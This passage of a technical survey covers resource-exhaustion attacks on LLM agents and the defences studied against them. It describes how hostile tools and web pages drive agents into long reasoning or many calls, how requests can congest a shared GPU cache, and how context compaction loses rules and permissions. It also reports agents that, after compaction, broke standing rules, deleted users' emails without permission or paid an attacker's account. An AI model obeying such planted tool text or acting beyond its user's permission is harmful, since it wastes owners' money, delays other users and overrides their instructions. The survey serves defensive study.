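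Claude completed the two weaker versions with about four times its normal input. In the strongest version, it filled its context window, compacted the history and then failed to return the expected answer. That run cost the owner the most and was the only one in the table that produced nothing useful. Dong and colleagues had to combine counts from before and after compaction, so the run's total of 310,394 is less certain than the others.

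In the matched pair, the attack added nine model calls, six tool calls and 56 seconds. Whether anyone notices this extra work depends on the interface. A chat window may show all of the added tool calls, while a terminal that prints only short progress messages hides most of them. In a scheduled job, the extra work may go unnoticed until someone reads the logs or the bill.

### Longer reasoning, almost the same actions

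*OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) lengthens the model's reasoning between actions. A short text first leads the agent to open an attacker-controlled page, which contains a hard problem and guidance that encourages long reasoning from then on. Because the page stays in the history, the agent continues to reason at length after it returns to the original task. The attack is meant to leave the agent's later actions unchanged, so the page visit is the main visible difference.

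Li and colleagues tested agents for shopping, email and operating-system tasks. With Llama-3.1-70B, reasoning tokens rose by 9.7 to 10.8 times under attack, and a shopping task took 325 seconds instead of 30. Accuracy barely changed, but each setting had only 50 tasks, too few to rule out a drop of several percentage points. The token count includes only visible reasoning.

These factors apply only to runs in which the attack worked. It succeeded in 87% of shopping tasks when Li and colleagues optimised the attack text using Llama's internals. When they reused the same text on Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo, success fell to 26% and 21%. With a 21% success rate and a factor of 4.8, average reasoning would be only about 1.8 times the normal amount if failed attempts added none. Optimising directly against GPT-3.5 Turbo raised success to between 30% and 48%, depending on the agent and where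 the text appeared.

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, optimising the short text cost $9.75, and the search for effective page content used another 18.9 million tokens over 900 trial runs. An average trial used about 21,000 tokens, worth 1 to 3 cents at the prices Li and colleagues give. The attacker would need well over a thousand successful runs before the victims' losses exceeded the cost of the search. The text can be reused, but not reliably, since text optimised for one GPT-3.5 shopping task worked on 19% of others. The attack makes more sense for someone who wants to delay a service than for someone who wants to run up its bill.

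Li and colleagues also measured how much two defences disrupt legitimate tasks. One discards web content that seems irrelevant to the task. At a strict setting, it reduced the attack's success rate from 87% to 48%, but the agent's normal accuracy fell from 95% to 64%. The other stops a run when any single turn contains far more reasoning than usual. With the threshold at 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the attack still succeeded 58% of the time and 28% of legitimate tasks ended early. Because the attack spreads its reasoning over many turns, a limit on the running total might catch more of it than a limit on single turns, but it would still have trouble with legitimate tasks that are hard.

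### Faults in the agent's code

An agent can also run out of memory or disk space because of an ordinary programming mistake. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentDoS, a tool for finding such mistakes. It first searches an agent's source code for places where a request can make stored data grow, then uses fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs until something breaks. Because agents take requests in ordinary language, a model writes the inputs and revises them based on how much memory or disk space the last attempt used.

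Luo and colleagues ran AgentDoS on 20 popular open-source agents and found 36 previously unknown faults in 16 of them. Fifteen of the faults have received CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for publicly known vulnerabilities. One agent limited each download to 30 seconds and each session to about ten messages but never deleted the downloaded files, so an attacker could keep opening new sessions until the disk was full. Another kept its full chat history in memory but by default sent none of it to the model, so the history never filled the context window, and nothing else stopped it from growing.

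The study reports that AgentDoS found 94.7% of known faults, but most of those faults were known only because AgentDoS had found them. A better check is the random sample of 103 code locations that AgentDoS had not flagged, where Luo and colleagues found two real faults. If the same rate holds for the roughly 2,000 unflagged locations, AgentDoS missed about 39 faults and found only around half of the total, though an estimate based on two cases is very rough. The test machines were small, often with 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk, so the same faults would take longer to exhaust a larger server.

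The attacker in this study sends requests directly to an agent on the public web. An attacker who controls only a web page would first have to get the agent to perform the faulty operation, for example by leading it to download a large file.

A code fault can exhaust resources even when the model makes no bad decision. The agent that filled its disk did what its user asked, and its developers can fix the fault by deleting old files and limiting total storage. Luo and colleagues warn that strict limits can also stop legitimate work, such as a literature review that needs many documents. With the malicious MCP server, the harness correctly passes on a valid tool result and the model follows a plausible request. No line of code is wrong, and the developer would have to decide how much work a tool may reasonably cause.

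### Which results apply to the models of 2026

The four attacks on the model's behaviour involved different models and counted different things.

| Study | Newest models tested | Quantity counted | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Open-weight and mid-range models up to 2025 | Output tokens | 66–658 |
| Lee and colleagues, Qwen-Code | Open-weight models of 2025 | Input and output tokens | 5.5–142 |
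| Dong and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Input tokens | 2.7–16.4 |
| Li and colleagues, main attack | GPT-OSS-120B | Visible reasoning tokens | 5.1–10.8 |

None of these studies tested the strongest models of 2026. The *nM* argument and the cost of rereading apply to any model in an agent loop, however capable, but the amplification factors depend on how the model responds and what tools it has.

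The factors in the hundreds reported in *Beyond Max Tokens* are the least likely to apply to a current assistant with a command line, because it can generate the filler with a script. This may depend more on the tools than on the model's ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the oldest model in the OpenClaw tests, also switched to a script, whereas the simulated agents had only the attacker's tool for each question. A current model that can't run code might still have to write out the filler in full.

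There is little evidence that a stronger model would recognise when a tool requires an unreasonable amount of work. All three models in *Clawdrain* followed the skill's procedure, including the two from 2026. In *OTora*, the larger models reasoned longer under attack than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, though all of these models are now old. A better model may also be more persistent, which helps on a difficult task but uses more resources when a hostile tool keeps requiring another step.

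The *Clawdrain* figures are the best available guide for an assistant like OpenClaw running a mid-range model. Costs rose by about 3 to 15 times, with losses of up to 82 cents per request before cache discounts. Dong and colleagues stopped at five stages, but an attacker could choose more, which would raise the cost further until the history filled the context window, as it did for Claude.

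## Oversized context and the shared GPU cache

An attacker can raise an agent's costs by making a tool result longer, without adding any model calls. The harness resends the result with every later call, and the owner pays for it each time. The text also takes up KV cache on the server during those calls, which can delay other customers.

### Paying for one result 45 times

In the fifty-call run from the first section, which grows by 2,000 tokens per call, a 20,000-token result that arrives after call 5 adds 900,000 input tokens, because the model reads it in each of the 45 remaining calls. At the Opus prices given earlier, this costs $4.50 without prompt caching. With perfect caching, the first reading costs 12.5 cents and the other 44 cost 1 cent each, for a total of about 57 cents.

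The harness can truncate the result, store it outside the context, or clear it later. The table applies each method to the example. If the harness stores the result, it leaves a 200-token note in the context, and the agent makes one extra call to fetch a 2,000-token extract.

| Treatment of the 20,000-token result | Extra input tokens | Extra input cost, with caching |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it whole | 900,000 | $0.57 |
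| Cut it to 2,000 tokens | 90,000 | $0.06 |
| Store it and fetch one extract | 113,000 | $0.07 |
| Clear it before call 10 | 80,000 | $0.19 |
| Clear it before call 45 | 780,000 | $0.94 |

Clearing the result late costs more than keeping it, because removing it breaks the cache match and the server has to reprocess everything after it. If the result is cleared just before call 10, the server reprocesses only 6,000 tokens of existing history. Just before call 45, it reprocesses 76,000 tokens, which adds 44 cents to the bill and saves 6 cents. In this example, clearing lowers the bill only before about call 28, although a harness might still clear the result later to make room in the context window.

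### What each treatment loses

Truncation discards everything past the cutoff, and the harness usually can't locate the useful part. For example, the decisive error in a build log is often near the end. An attacker could pad the start of a page so that truncation limits resource use but removes the content the agent needs, causing the task to fail.

Honovich recommends in *Every LLM Tool Call Needs an Output Budget* that tools return the minimum useful information by default and offer a way to request more. This works for tools the owner controls, but a hostile tool can still return oversized output, so the harness needs its own limit. Chen and colleagues enforce a maximum result size in the software that connects each tool to the harness. They also divide a task into subtasks and limit how much text passes from one to the next.

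Storing the result behind a reference keeps all of it, but the agent has to identify when it needs part of it and what to look for. Each fetch usually takes another model call, which rereads the whole history. Hostile text in one extract could also cause the agent to fetch another.

Clearing a tool result after the model has read it in full keeps any conclusions the model wrote down but loses the other details. Lu and colleagues point out that tool results may stay useful for longer than ordinary conversation because later actions depend on them. Summaries can replace them, but they cost money to produce and may lose information. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes another risk, that shortening the history can remove or weaken an instruction, so that the agent breaks a rule without being told to.

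### Persistent Billable State

Zhang and colleagues use the term "persistent billable state" for tool results that carry over into later billed calls. They ran 12 tasks under three policies to measure the cost of keeping these results, using models hosted by Groq and Mistral. Depending on the policy, the harness kept all earlier results, replaced them with short markers, or replaced them with lists of facts extracted by an ordinary program.

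In one version of the tasks, each new result repeated the facts gathered so far. Keeping the full history then cost 21% to 36% more than the other two policies. In another version, each result held a record that the agent needed later. With markers, the agent completed only 2 of 12 tasks on each provider. With extracted facts, it completed 10 on one and 11 on the other. This is good evidence for compression when results are structured records. Writing a program to find the important facts in an unfamiliar web page would be harder.

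In the same study's attack experiments, Zhang and colleagues ran 243 sessions across six model families. Most used a tool that returned padded but plausible results and encouraged further calls, and the rest were harmless, for comparison. In the worst session, total input reached 14,293 times the input of the first call. This ratio compares a run with its own first call instead of with a normal run, so it is not an amplification factor as defined earlier. The first input was also small, since each attack began with a message of 2 to 10 tokens.

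Normal sessions also score well above 1 on this measure. On Mistral Large, which produced the maximum, the median was 24 for normal sessions and 4,337 for the simplest attack, about 180 times as high. The 69 attacked sessions with list prices cost 82 cents on average and $3.40 at most, while nine normal sessions averaged 1.4 cents.

Most of that increase depended on keeping the agent running. When Zhang and colleagues compared attacked and normal sessions with four tool calls each, the attacked sessions cost only 0.88 to 1.31 times as much. On Llama-3.3-70B, the simplest attack always ended within two turns, and total input averaged 23 times the first call's input. A version that started with small results and enlarged them later averaged 386 times the first call's input.

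### Four limits in the harness

Zhang and colleagues propose four limits, which the harness checks before it sends a result back to the model. They tested strict, moderate and relaxed settings.

| Limit on | Moderate setting |
|---|---|
| Input size | 20,000 tokens per turn, 50,000 per session |
| Growth between calls | 10,000 tokens, or less if the first input was small |
| Tool use | 5 consecutive turns with tool calls, 3 calls per turn, 15 calls in total |
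| Spending | $0.10 per session |

The limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks in replay, at all three settings. The growth limit usually acted first, and it would also catch the 20,000-token result in the example. It raised two false alarms in 1,050 harmless scenarios, but those scenarios averaged about three turns, much shorter than many real sessions.

The settings would block a lot of ordinary work if applied unchanged to coding agents. Even the relaxed setting allows only 100,000 input tokens per turn, less than the median cached history in the Claude Code and Codex sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected. Zhang and colleagues advise operators to choose their own values.

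In their tests on longer tasks, the moderate limit on tool use interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps. A revised rule that also checked whether the history was growing interrupted none, although the spending limit still stopped seven. In a separate test of 24 workflows, 13 succeeded under a fixed limit of 10 cents. When the harness raised the limit to 13 and then 16 cents as it verified progress, 22 succeeded, and the average cost rose from 9.9 to 11.3 cents. The test did not include a fixed limit of 16 cents, so the improvement may come partly from the larger budget. The method also requires tasks whose progress a program can check.

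The spending limit blocks further calls once a session reaches it, but does not cap the call in progress. In one test, a session with a 10-cent limit spent 10.5 cents. A more expensive model or a longer reply could overshoot by more.

Zhang and colleagues also scanned 3,830 public repositories of MCP servers and connection software. They found signs of at least one of the four kinds of limit in 71 repositories, and none had signs of all four. But they argue that these limits belong in the harness, so the scan provides little evidence of how many harnesses have them.

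### How a server hands out its cache

A 20,000-token result takes up about 5.2 GB of KV cache during a call to Qwen3-32B. A server that runs the model for several customers has to fit this alongside their requests.

vLLM, a widely used open-source serving system, divides the GPU memory available for the cache into blocks of equal size. A request receives enough blocks for its input, then another block whenever its reply fills the last one. It holds all of them until the reply ends, because each new token depends on the keys and values of the earlier ones. vLLM does not set blocks aside for the rest of the reply, whose length it cannot know. This lets more requests run at once, but together they can outgrow the memory.

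Each model call in an agent's run is a separate request. The server frees that request's cache blocks when the call ends, though it may keep their contents for prompt caching until it needs the space.

With continuous batching, a server works on many requests together, and when one finishes, a waiting request can take its place before the others are done. A long reply alone therefore barely delays other users. In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested a server with room for 16 simultaneous requests. When 50% to 75% of requests came from an attack that prolongs replies, other users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token. Later tokens arrived about 7% more slowly, because the GPU had more stored keys and values to read at every step.

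### Blocking and thrashing

This protection depends on free memory. By default, vLLM admits waiting requests in order of arrival and stops at the first one that does not fit. Suppose 40 blocks are free, the first waiting request needs 60, and each of the next eight needs 5. All eight would fit, but none can start until running requests release another 20 blocks or the first request leaves the queue, even if the GPU has computing power to spare.

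An agent with a long history can both cause this blockage and suffer from it. A 100,000-token input to Qwen3-32B needs about 26 GB of cache before the reply can start, or less if the server still holds part of that cache from an earlier call.

Requests that are already running can also run out of blocks. The server then has to preempt one, interrupting it and taking its memory. vLLM usually chooses the request it admitted most recently and puts it at the front of the queue. Before that request can continue, the server must either recompute its keys and values or copy them back from ordinary memory. Recomputation is especially slow for long contexts, because part of the work grows with the square of the length.

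The request may lose its memory again soon after it returns. Thrashing is repeated eviction and recovery with little output in between. Shi and colleagues recorded one request that paused for 21.5 seconds, produced 28 tokens, and then paused again for 26.3 seconds. They had reduced the GPU memory to make the problem easier to observe.

Thrashing also occurred without that reduction and without an attacker. Shi and colleagues gave three existing serving systems 399 difficult mathematics problems, for which the median reply was about 17,000 tokens. In each system, 21% to 23% of requests stalled for more than a minute, and about one in six stalled for more than five minutes.

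### An attack on the serving system

Wang and colleagues designed an attack that deliberately causes this congestion. Their attacker is a customer who sends requests directly, not an outsider who controls what an agent reads. The attacker first fills the cache with requests that produce long replies, then sends smaller requests to keep it nearly full, so that the server repeatedly preempts and restores requests. The attacker can tell how full the cache is from the speed of the replies it receives.

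The main experiments used vLLM's default settings, one GPU and small models. With ordinary text prompts, the average delays for other users were as follows.

| Model | Wait for first token | Time per later token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 s → 11.05 s | 35 ms → 194 ms |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 s → 97.83 s | 68 ms → 244 ms |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 s → 5.31 s | 38 ms → 90 ms |

Wang and colleagues report first-token delays of 75 to 742 times the normal wait, but that range covers only the first two models. The factor for the third is 68. Each attack cost less than a dollar at the token prices they assumed. These factors are averages, and some waits were very long. On Qwen3-8B, the 99th percentile was 400 seconds.

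Attacks based on long replies can still be harmful. In their results for the DeepSeek model, an older attack of this kind made other users wait 13.3 seconds on average, longer than the 5.3 seconds in the table. Long replies do little harm while the cache has room, but enough of them can fill it.

Reserving memory in advance did not prevent the problem either. SGLang, another serving system, counts up to 4,096 future tokens against its memory budget for each request it admits. Hostile requests can use up this budget before they fill the memory itself. On Gemma3-12B, the new attack raised the average wait to 212 seconds, and an older attack raised it to 267 seconds.

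More GPUs helped against an attack of fixed strength. Delays fell substantially when Wang and colleagues ran the model on four GPUs instead of two, and with eight the attack no longer worked. However, an attacker with a larger budget could send more requests.

### Can tool results fill the cache?

A hostile tool could create similar pressure through honest customers' agents, but Wang and colleagues did not test this. An attacker who writes only tool results would find it harder to time the load because they do not receive the model's replies directly. Timing is not essential, though. When Wang and colleagues filled the cache without adjusting to its state, the average wait on Qwen3-8B was 3.6 seconds, about 24 times the normal wait but less than a third of the full attack's effect.

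The closest evidence is the delayed-result attack by Zhou and colleagues, which raised peak cache occupancy to between 35% and 74%. They ran 25 attacked queries at a time on a machine with eight H200 GPUs. The ordinary workload running alongside those queries slowed down even though the cache never filled.

These measurements show that tool results can slow a shared server, but not that they can block its queue. If cache occupancy grows in proportion to the number of attacked queries, roughly 34 to 71 simultaneous ones would fill that machine's cache. Fewer would be enough if the server were already busy with ordinary requests.

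### Limiting how long a request waits

Shi and colleagues built Stint, a serving system meant to reduce thrashing. It estimates how much output each request has left and tries not to interrupt those that are nearly finished. When it preempts a request, it saves the request's keys and values in ordinary memory if there is room. A request that has waited too long gets priority to return, and the server can't preempt it again until it has produced a set amount of new output.

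On the mathematics problems, no request paused for more than 50 seconds with Stint, while the longest pauses in the existing systems lasted 11 to 14 minutes. Stint also completed 12% more work per unit of time than the same serving software with recomputation. But it paused most long requests once, for about 30 seconds, and needed more ordinary memory. It brought no benefit on workloads with short replies.

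The 50 seconds is the maximum measured for one honest workload and does not guarantee capacity. An attacker's requests would also gain priority as they waited and get the same protection when they returned. Stint limits pauses only after a request has started, so a new request can still wait a long time to be admitted. The server could avoid preemption by admitting fewer requests, but in Shi and colleagues' tests, a simple cap on simultaneous requests delayed the first token by several minutes.

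### Which measures protect whom

The owner of an attacked agent pays for the extra tokens and may lose the task if the context window or budget runs out. Other customers on the same server get slower answers or none, but they normally pay nothing extra because providers charge by the token. A measure that helps one group may therefore do little for the other.

| Measure | Owner of the attacked agent | Other customers |
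|---|---|---|
| Shorten or store large results | Lowers the bill, but the agent may miss information | Reduces the cache this agent uses |
| Limit a run's calls or spending | Limits the loss, but the task may fail | Ends this run sooner, but many such runs can still fill the cache |
| Limit each customer's share of the cache | Does not limit the total bill, and may delay the agent | Stops one customer from filling the cache |
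| Let smaller requests pass a blocked one | No saving, and a long request may wait longer | Lets short requests start |
| Give priority to requests stalled after preemption | Shortens the longest pauses | Shortens the longest pauses, but not the wait to enter |
| Add GPUs | Does not lower the bill | Raises the load needed to fill the cache |

Wang and colleagues warn that strict fairness between requests can leave legitimate users with long contexts waiting indefinitely. Many agents have long contexts, so letting small requests go first would protect chat users partly by delaying agent users, including those who aren't under attack.

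An attacker with several accounts can get around a per-account cache quota, so Wang and colleagues recommend applying the quota to the person or company behind the accounts. This does not protect against a hostile page that many customers' agents read at the same time, because their combined requests could fill the cache even if every customer stayed within the quota.

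## What happens when memory fills up

An agent that keeps working eventually fills its context window, even if the harness shortens each tool result. The harness can then refuse further input, drop some messages, clear old tool results, or replace the history with a summary. The last three let the agent continue, but without some of the text it was relying on.

### Four ways to make room

Refusing input preserves everything in the context but ends the session. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, put short facts about drugs into the 200,000-token window of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and asked questions about them. Accuracy stayed at or near 100% up to 7,200 facts, but by 7,400 the input was too long and accuracy fell to zero.

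Dropping messages needs no extra model call. Tirmazi and colleagues describe several ways to do this. OpenAI's Assistants API can keep only the most recent messages, or remove messages from the middle until the rest fits. LangChain, a framework for building agents, has a function that can drop the oldest messages. Dropping the oldest may remove the user's original request, while dropping the middle may remove decisions that later work depends on.

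Some agents clear tool results before they change the rest of the history. OpenCode can delete the output of old tool calls. Claude Code first tries measures that take little compute, such as compressing large tool outputs, and only then uses a model to write a summary.

Codex and Gemini CLI rely on summaries alone. Codex has a token threshold for each model, somewhat below the size of the context window. When the context crosses this threshold, Codex sends the whole history to the model with a fixed instruction to summarise it, and the summary replaces the history. Gemini CLI does this at a configurable percentage of the window and asks for a summary with a fixed structure.

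Tirmazi and colleagues give 95% of the allowed window as an example trigger for compaction. The run from the first section starts at 4,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per call, so with a 200,000-token window it would reach 95% at call 94. Some harnesses compact much earlier, partly because models reason less reliably over long inputs.

Codex warns users that long conversations and repeated compaction can reduce accuracy, as Tirmazi and colleagues note. Each compaction works from the previous summary, so anything the first summary left out is usually missing from the second. Summarizing the full transcript again for every query could recover some of this information, but would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that one 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history would cost $13 with Claude Fable 5 and take about 26 minutes.

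### Rules that the summary leaves out

A summary for an agent mainly covers the goal, the progress so far and the next steps. A standing rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, may be irrelevant to the current step, so the summariser may leave it out.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured how often agents break such rules after ordinary compaction. Each test session began with a rule, continued with a long series of harmless tasks, and ended with a request that broke the rule. The agent had to respond with a single tool call, which a program checked for the forbidden effect. Chen ran nine tasks three times on each of seven models, for 27 runs per model in each condition.

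| Model | Violations with no rule | With the rule in full context | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

Two models broke the rule more often after compaction than when they had never been given it. Chen suggests that the summary makes the pending request look normal. For DeepSeek, though, the difference of 16 runs against 10 could be chance.

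The missing rule causes the violations, not simply the length of the session. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule in 60% of runs when Chen gave it a summary without the rule, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

Chen also swapped summaries between models. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs with its own summaries and in 53% with DeepSeek's. The model acting on the summary also mattered. With DeepSeek's summaries, violations ranged from 33% when Claude acted on them to 93% when DeepSeek did. The results therefore only partly support Chen's conclusion that the model writing the summary determines the failure, not the model acting on it.

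After compaction, violations rose most for rules specific to one organisation, by 50 percentage points compared with 6 points for general safety rules. The models usually refuse to disclose a customer's social security number whether or not a rule forbids it, but they have no reason to avoid sending an email in French unless a rule forbids it.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour in a test based on a reported incident in which OpenClaw deleted a user's emails. They asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete and told it not to act until the user said so. After the harness compacted the context at 100,000 tokens, they sent a scripted message that told the agent to continue but gave no permission to delete anything.

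The agent deleted no emails before compaction, but deleted some in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%). In the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction, the agent deleted emails in two (8%). These are not 100 independent tests, because the sessions came from 20 random seeds, each with five versions of the follow-up message. Even so, the 37% is close to Chen's result. Chen had three models judge 81 compacted sessions, and agents broke the rule in 40% of those where the summary omitted it and in none where the summary kept it.

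### What affects the loss

Shorter summaries lose more rules. When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules kept fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. The 30% in the main experiment therefore depends on its tight word limit, and a harness that allows longer summaries may do better.

Wang and colleagues varied the length of the history instead and kept the summary about the same size. In tool-use sessions of 10,000 tokens, up to about 90% of constraints survived. At 100,000 tokens, the best open-weight summariser in their main comparison preserved just over a third. Across all the methods and session types they tested, the average was 17%.

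That average may be too pessimistic, because many of the long histories were separate conversations on similar topics joined together, with a constraint inserted at the start. A summariser could reasonably treat such an instruction as out of date. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints already present in real GitHub issues, using the coding sessions that resolved those issues. No method kept more than 28.6% of them, so the loss is not just a product of the artificial histories.

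Constraints usually survived more often when the user gave them late in the session or marked them as important, but most still disappeared. With one summariser, adding the word "important" raised retention from 24% to 38%.

The method of compaction also affects how often violations occur. In Chen's comparison, keeping only recent messages led to violations in 38% of runs and an ordinary summary in 26%. Keeping the beginning and end of the history led to none, because the rule was at the beginning. This method would not help with a rule the user added halfway through.

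Many harnesses never compact the system message, which contains the developer's standing instructions. Chen found no increase in violations when a rule was in the system message. When the same rule came from a user message, a memory entry or a tool result, violations rose by 50, 45 and 33 points respectively.

Repeated compaction makes the loss worse. Zahn and Chana mentioned 20 project decisions in an 88-turn conversation, such as a ban on a particular database, and then had the model summarise it repeatedly. On average, 91% of the decisions remained after one round, 62% after two and 46% after three. Total compression also rose from 9-fold to 31-fold, so the experiment does not show how much of the loss comes from repetition rather than heavier compression.

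None of these losses requires an attacker, but Chen found that hostile content can make them more likely.

### Facts that the summary leaves out

Zahn and Chana also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compress 2,000 drug facts to about a thirty-seventh of their length. The model then answered 8 of 20 questions correctly and said it lacked the information for the other 12.

The 40% figure is uncertain, partly because the test had only 20 questions. It is also hard to reconcile with a later comparison of four models, in which the same model scored 25% after twofold compression and 0% after 5-, 10- and 20-fold compression, all much lower ratios than the one that produced the 40%. The best model in that comparison, Claude Opus, fell from 80% at twofold compression to 5% at 20-fold. All the results point to heavy losses, but the exact rate depends on details of the test.

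Thousands of unrelated measurements are also an extreme case, since a short summary can't preserve them all. A coding session contains much more text that an agent can safely forget. But it may contain a few exact values, such as a port number or the line where an error occurred, that the agent will need again.

An agent may notice a missing fact when it tries to use it, and can then reread the file. A missing rule is harder to notice because the agent can carry out the next step without it. Zahn and Chana report that after losing a project decision, models used common defaults and showed no sign of uncertainty.

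### Keeping rules out of the summary

The harness can store rules separately and restore them to the context after each compaction, so they do not depend on the summary. Chen calls this constraint pinning. It brought violations back to zero for all seven models and took about 47 tokens. The agents also completed 99% of permitted versions of the same actions, so the pinned rule did not make them refuse legitimate work.

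Pinning requires something to recognise the rules first. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any constraint into a list, which the harness appended to the summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the constraints in their artificial histories. When they asked a model to choose between an action that obeyed the constraint and one that broke it, it chose correctly about 54% of the time without the list, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 93% to 96% of the time with it.

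A model may not follow a rule even when the rule is in its context. In the inbox test, repeating the instruction straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some summaries had already changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them, which may explain why the reminder often failed. Pinning also worked less well when later text, purportedly from the agent's operator, cancelled the rule. Violations then rose to 17%, or to 10% when the harness labelled the rule as one that such text could not override.

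### Permissions after compaction

A harness can enforce permissions with a program instead of relying on the model to follow a rule. In Progent, a model reads the user's latest message and lists the tools and arguments the request requires, and a program blocks any other call. This protects against instructions hidden in a document, provided that the message the model reads really came from the user.

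After compaction, text in a user message often does not come from the user. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions, 1,008 in Codex and 100 in Claude Code. Each time, the harness inserted the summary as a user message. A system like Progent could then mistake text written by a model, partly based on documents from strangers, for the user's own request.

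Suppose a user gives the agent a landlord's account number and asks what a notice says, and an attacker has put a different account number in the notice. After compaction, the user asks the agent to pay the rent. Fei and colleagues tested this with 320 summaries written by recent models. When GPT-4o derived the permissions from the summary, they allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases, compared with 59% for GPT-5.5. The rate was zero for both models when they worked from the user's own messages. The summary still contained the correct number but no longer reliably showed which number came from the user.

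Deriving the permissions once, from the first request, would avoid the problem, but the agent could then do little beyond that request. In sessions with two tasks and no attack, agents with fixed permissions completed the second task in 7 of 60 cases, compared with 41 of 60 when the harness derived new permissions for each request.

Fei and colleagues instead give the agent and the permission system different inputs. The agent reads the summary as before. The harness attaches a cryptographic code to each user message when it arrives and carries the message unchanged across compaction. The permission system reads only these messages and blocks all tool calls if any message is missing, altered, repeated or out of order. An attacker who can tamper with the stored messages may stop the agent from working, but cannot add a permission.

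The test used 40 attacked sessions from AgentDojo, a security benchmark. After compaction, the attacker's action succeeded in 7 sessions without the protection, and in none with it while the agent was reading a summary. The agent completed 19 of the users' 40 tasks when the harness presented the summary as a tool result, compared with 27 without compaction. When the agent read the user's original messages instead of the summary, it completed 26, although one attack succeeded. These were replayed benchmark sessions, so the method still needs testing in a working product.

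The protection covers only what the user has said. If the user asks the agent to pay whatever account appears on an invoice, the agent can't tell from a perfect copy of that request whether the invoice is genuine. Fei and colleagues prove that no system can tell a forged record from a real one by text alone if the two look the same. The document's source would have to authenticate it.

Stored messages also take up space and accumulate over the session. Outsiders cannot add to them directly unless the user pastes in their text, so these messages are much easier to limit than tool results, which outsiders can make as long as the harness allows.

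### Why persistent memory keeps growing

Compaction limits the context but not persistent memory, and it can even add to it. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways in which agents create entries:

- A message or document tells the agent to remember something.
- The agent's standing instructions tell it to save anything that seems relevant.
- The harness saves a summary when the context fills up or the session ends.
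- The agent turns a completed task into a procedure for later use.

All four can happen during routine work, and Dash and colleagues note that usually nothing checks an entry after the model decides to save it and before it is stored. In their tests on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, about half of the attempts to plant an entry succeeded. A planted entry counts as resource exhaustion, as defined earlier, only if it fills the memory or displaces something.

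Agents need a separate rule for deleting memories. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that sensitive content can accumulate indefinitely if entries never expire and users cannot delete them. Useless content can accumulate in the same way. When an agent saves a note, it is rarely clear whether the note will be needed again, so keeping everything can seem safer.

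This becomes expensive when the harness loads an entire notes file into each session, as some harnesses do. If the file reaches 10,000 tokens, a run of fifty calls reads 500,000 extra tokens, which costs about 31 cents at the Opus prices given earlier, even with perfect caching. This cost recurs every session, and in the example run the file also makes compaction happen five calls earlier.

### Crowding without a full disk

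Other harnesses search the memory and load only the best matches. Typically, the search turns the current situation and each entry into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and returns the entries whose numbers are most similar. This keeps the amount of text loaded steady as the memory grows, but useful entries can be left out because only a few are loaded.

If the search returns five entries and a useful note ranks third, saving three new entries that match the situation more closely pushes the note to sixth place, and the model no longer receives it. The note is still on the disk, which may be almost empty, so more storage would not help. Repetitive, slightly relevant entries are enough to displace the note, even if they are neither false nor hostile.

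Zahn and Chana's tests suggest that similarity between stored facts affects search more than the number of facts does. A search that returned five results led to correct answers for every collection they tried, from 100 to 10,000 facts. A separate test used 40 documents in ten groups, and the documents in each group had nearly identical wording but different values. The search ranked the right document first only 20% of the time. Five results could still have included the right document because the groups were small, but larger groups would push some documents off the list. Zahn and Chana avoid this by storing each fact under an exact key, although their method missed 20% of facts when the question used unusual wording.

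Poorly chosen memories can also make an agent perform worse than it would with no memory. In *AdMem*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on 707 tasks in eight domains, including household simulations, online shopping and text adventures. Without memory across tasks, the agent solved 388. With an existing method that saves reusable workflows from earlier tasks, it solved 312 and did worse than without memory in seven of the eight domains. With AdMem, their own system, it solved 441.

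AdMem scores, merges and deletes entries, and its authors attribute much of its advantage to this. But AdMem differs from the workflow method in what it saves and how it plans, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of deletion. The comparison does show that even on tasks with no attacker, saved experience can reduce performance well before storage runs out.

### When outside text affects eviction

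Eviction can remove this clutter, but it needs a rule for which entries to keep. If that rule depends on text from outsiders, they can influence which entries the agent deletes.

| Entry to delete first | How outside text can affect the choice |
|---|---|
| The oldest | Material that leads to many new entries pushes out old ones, however useful they are |
| The least recently or least often retrieved | What the agent reads affects its searches, and so which entries count as used |
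| The one a model rates least important | The rating depends on how the entry is worded |
| The one with the worst record of success | The agent often judges success from what a tool or web page reports |

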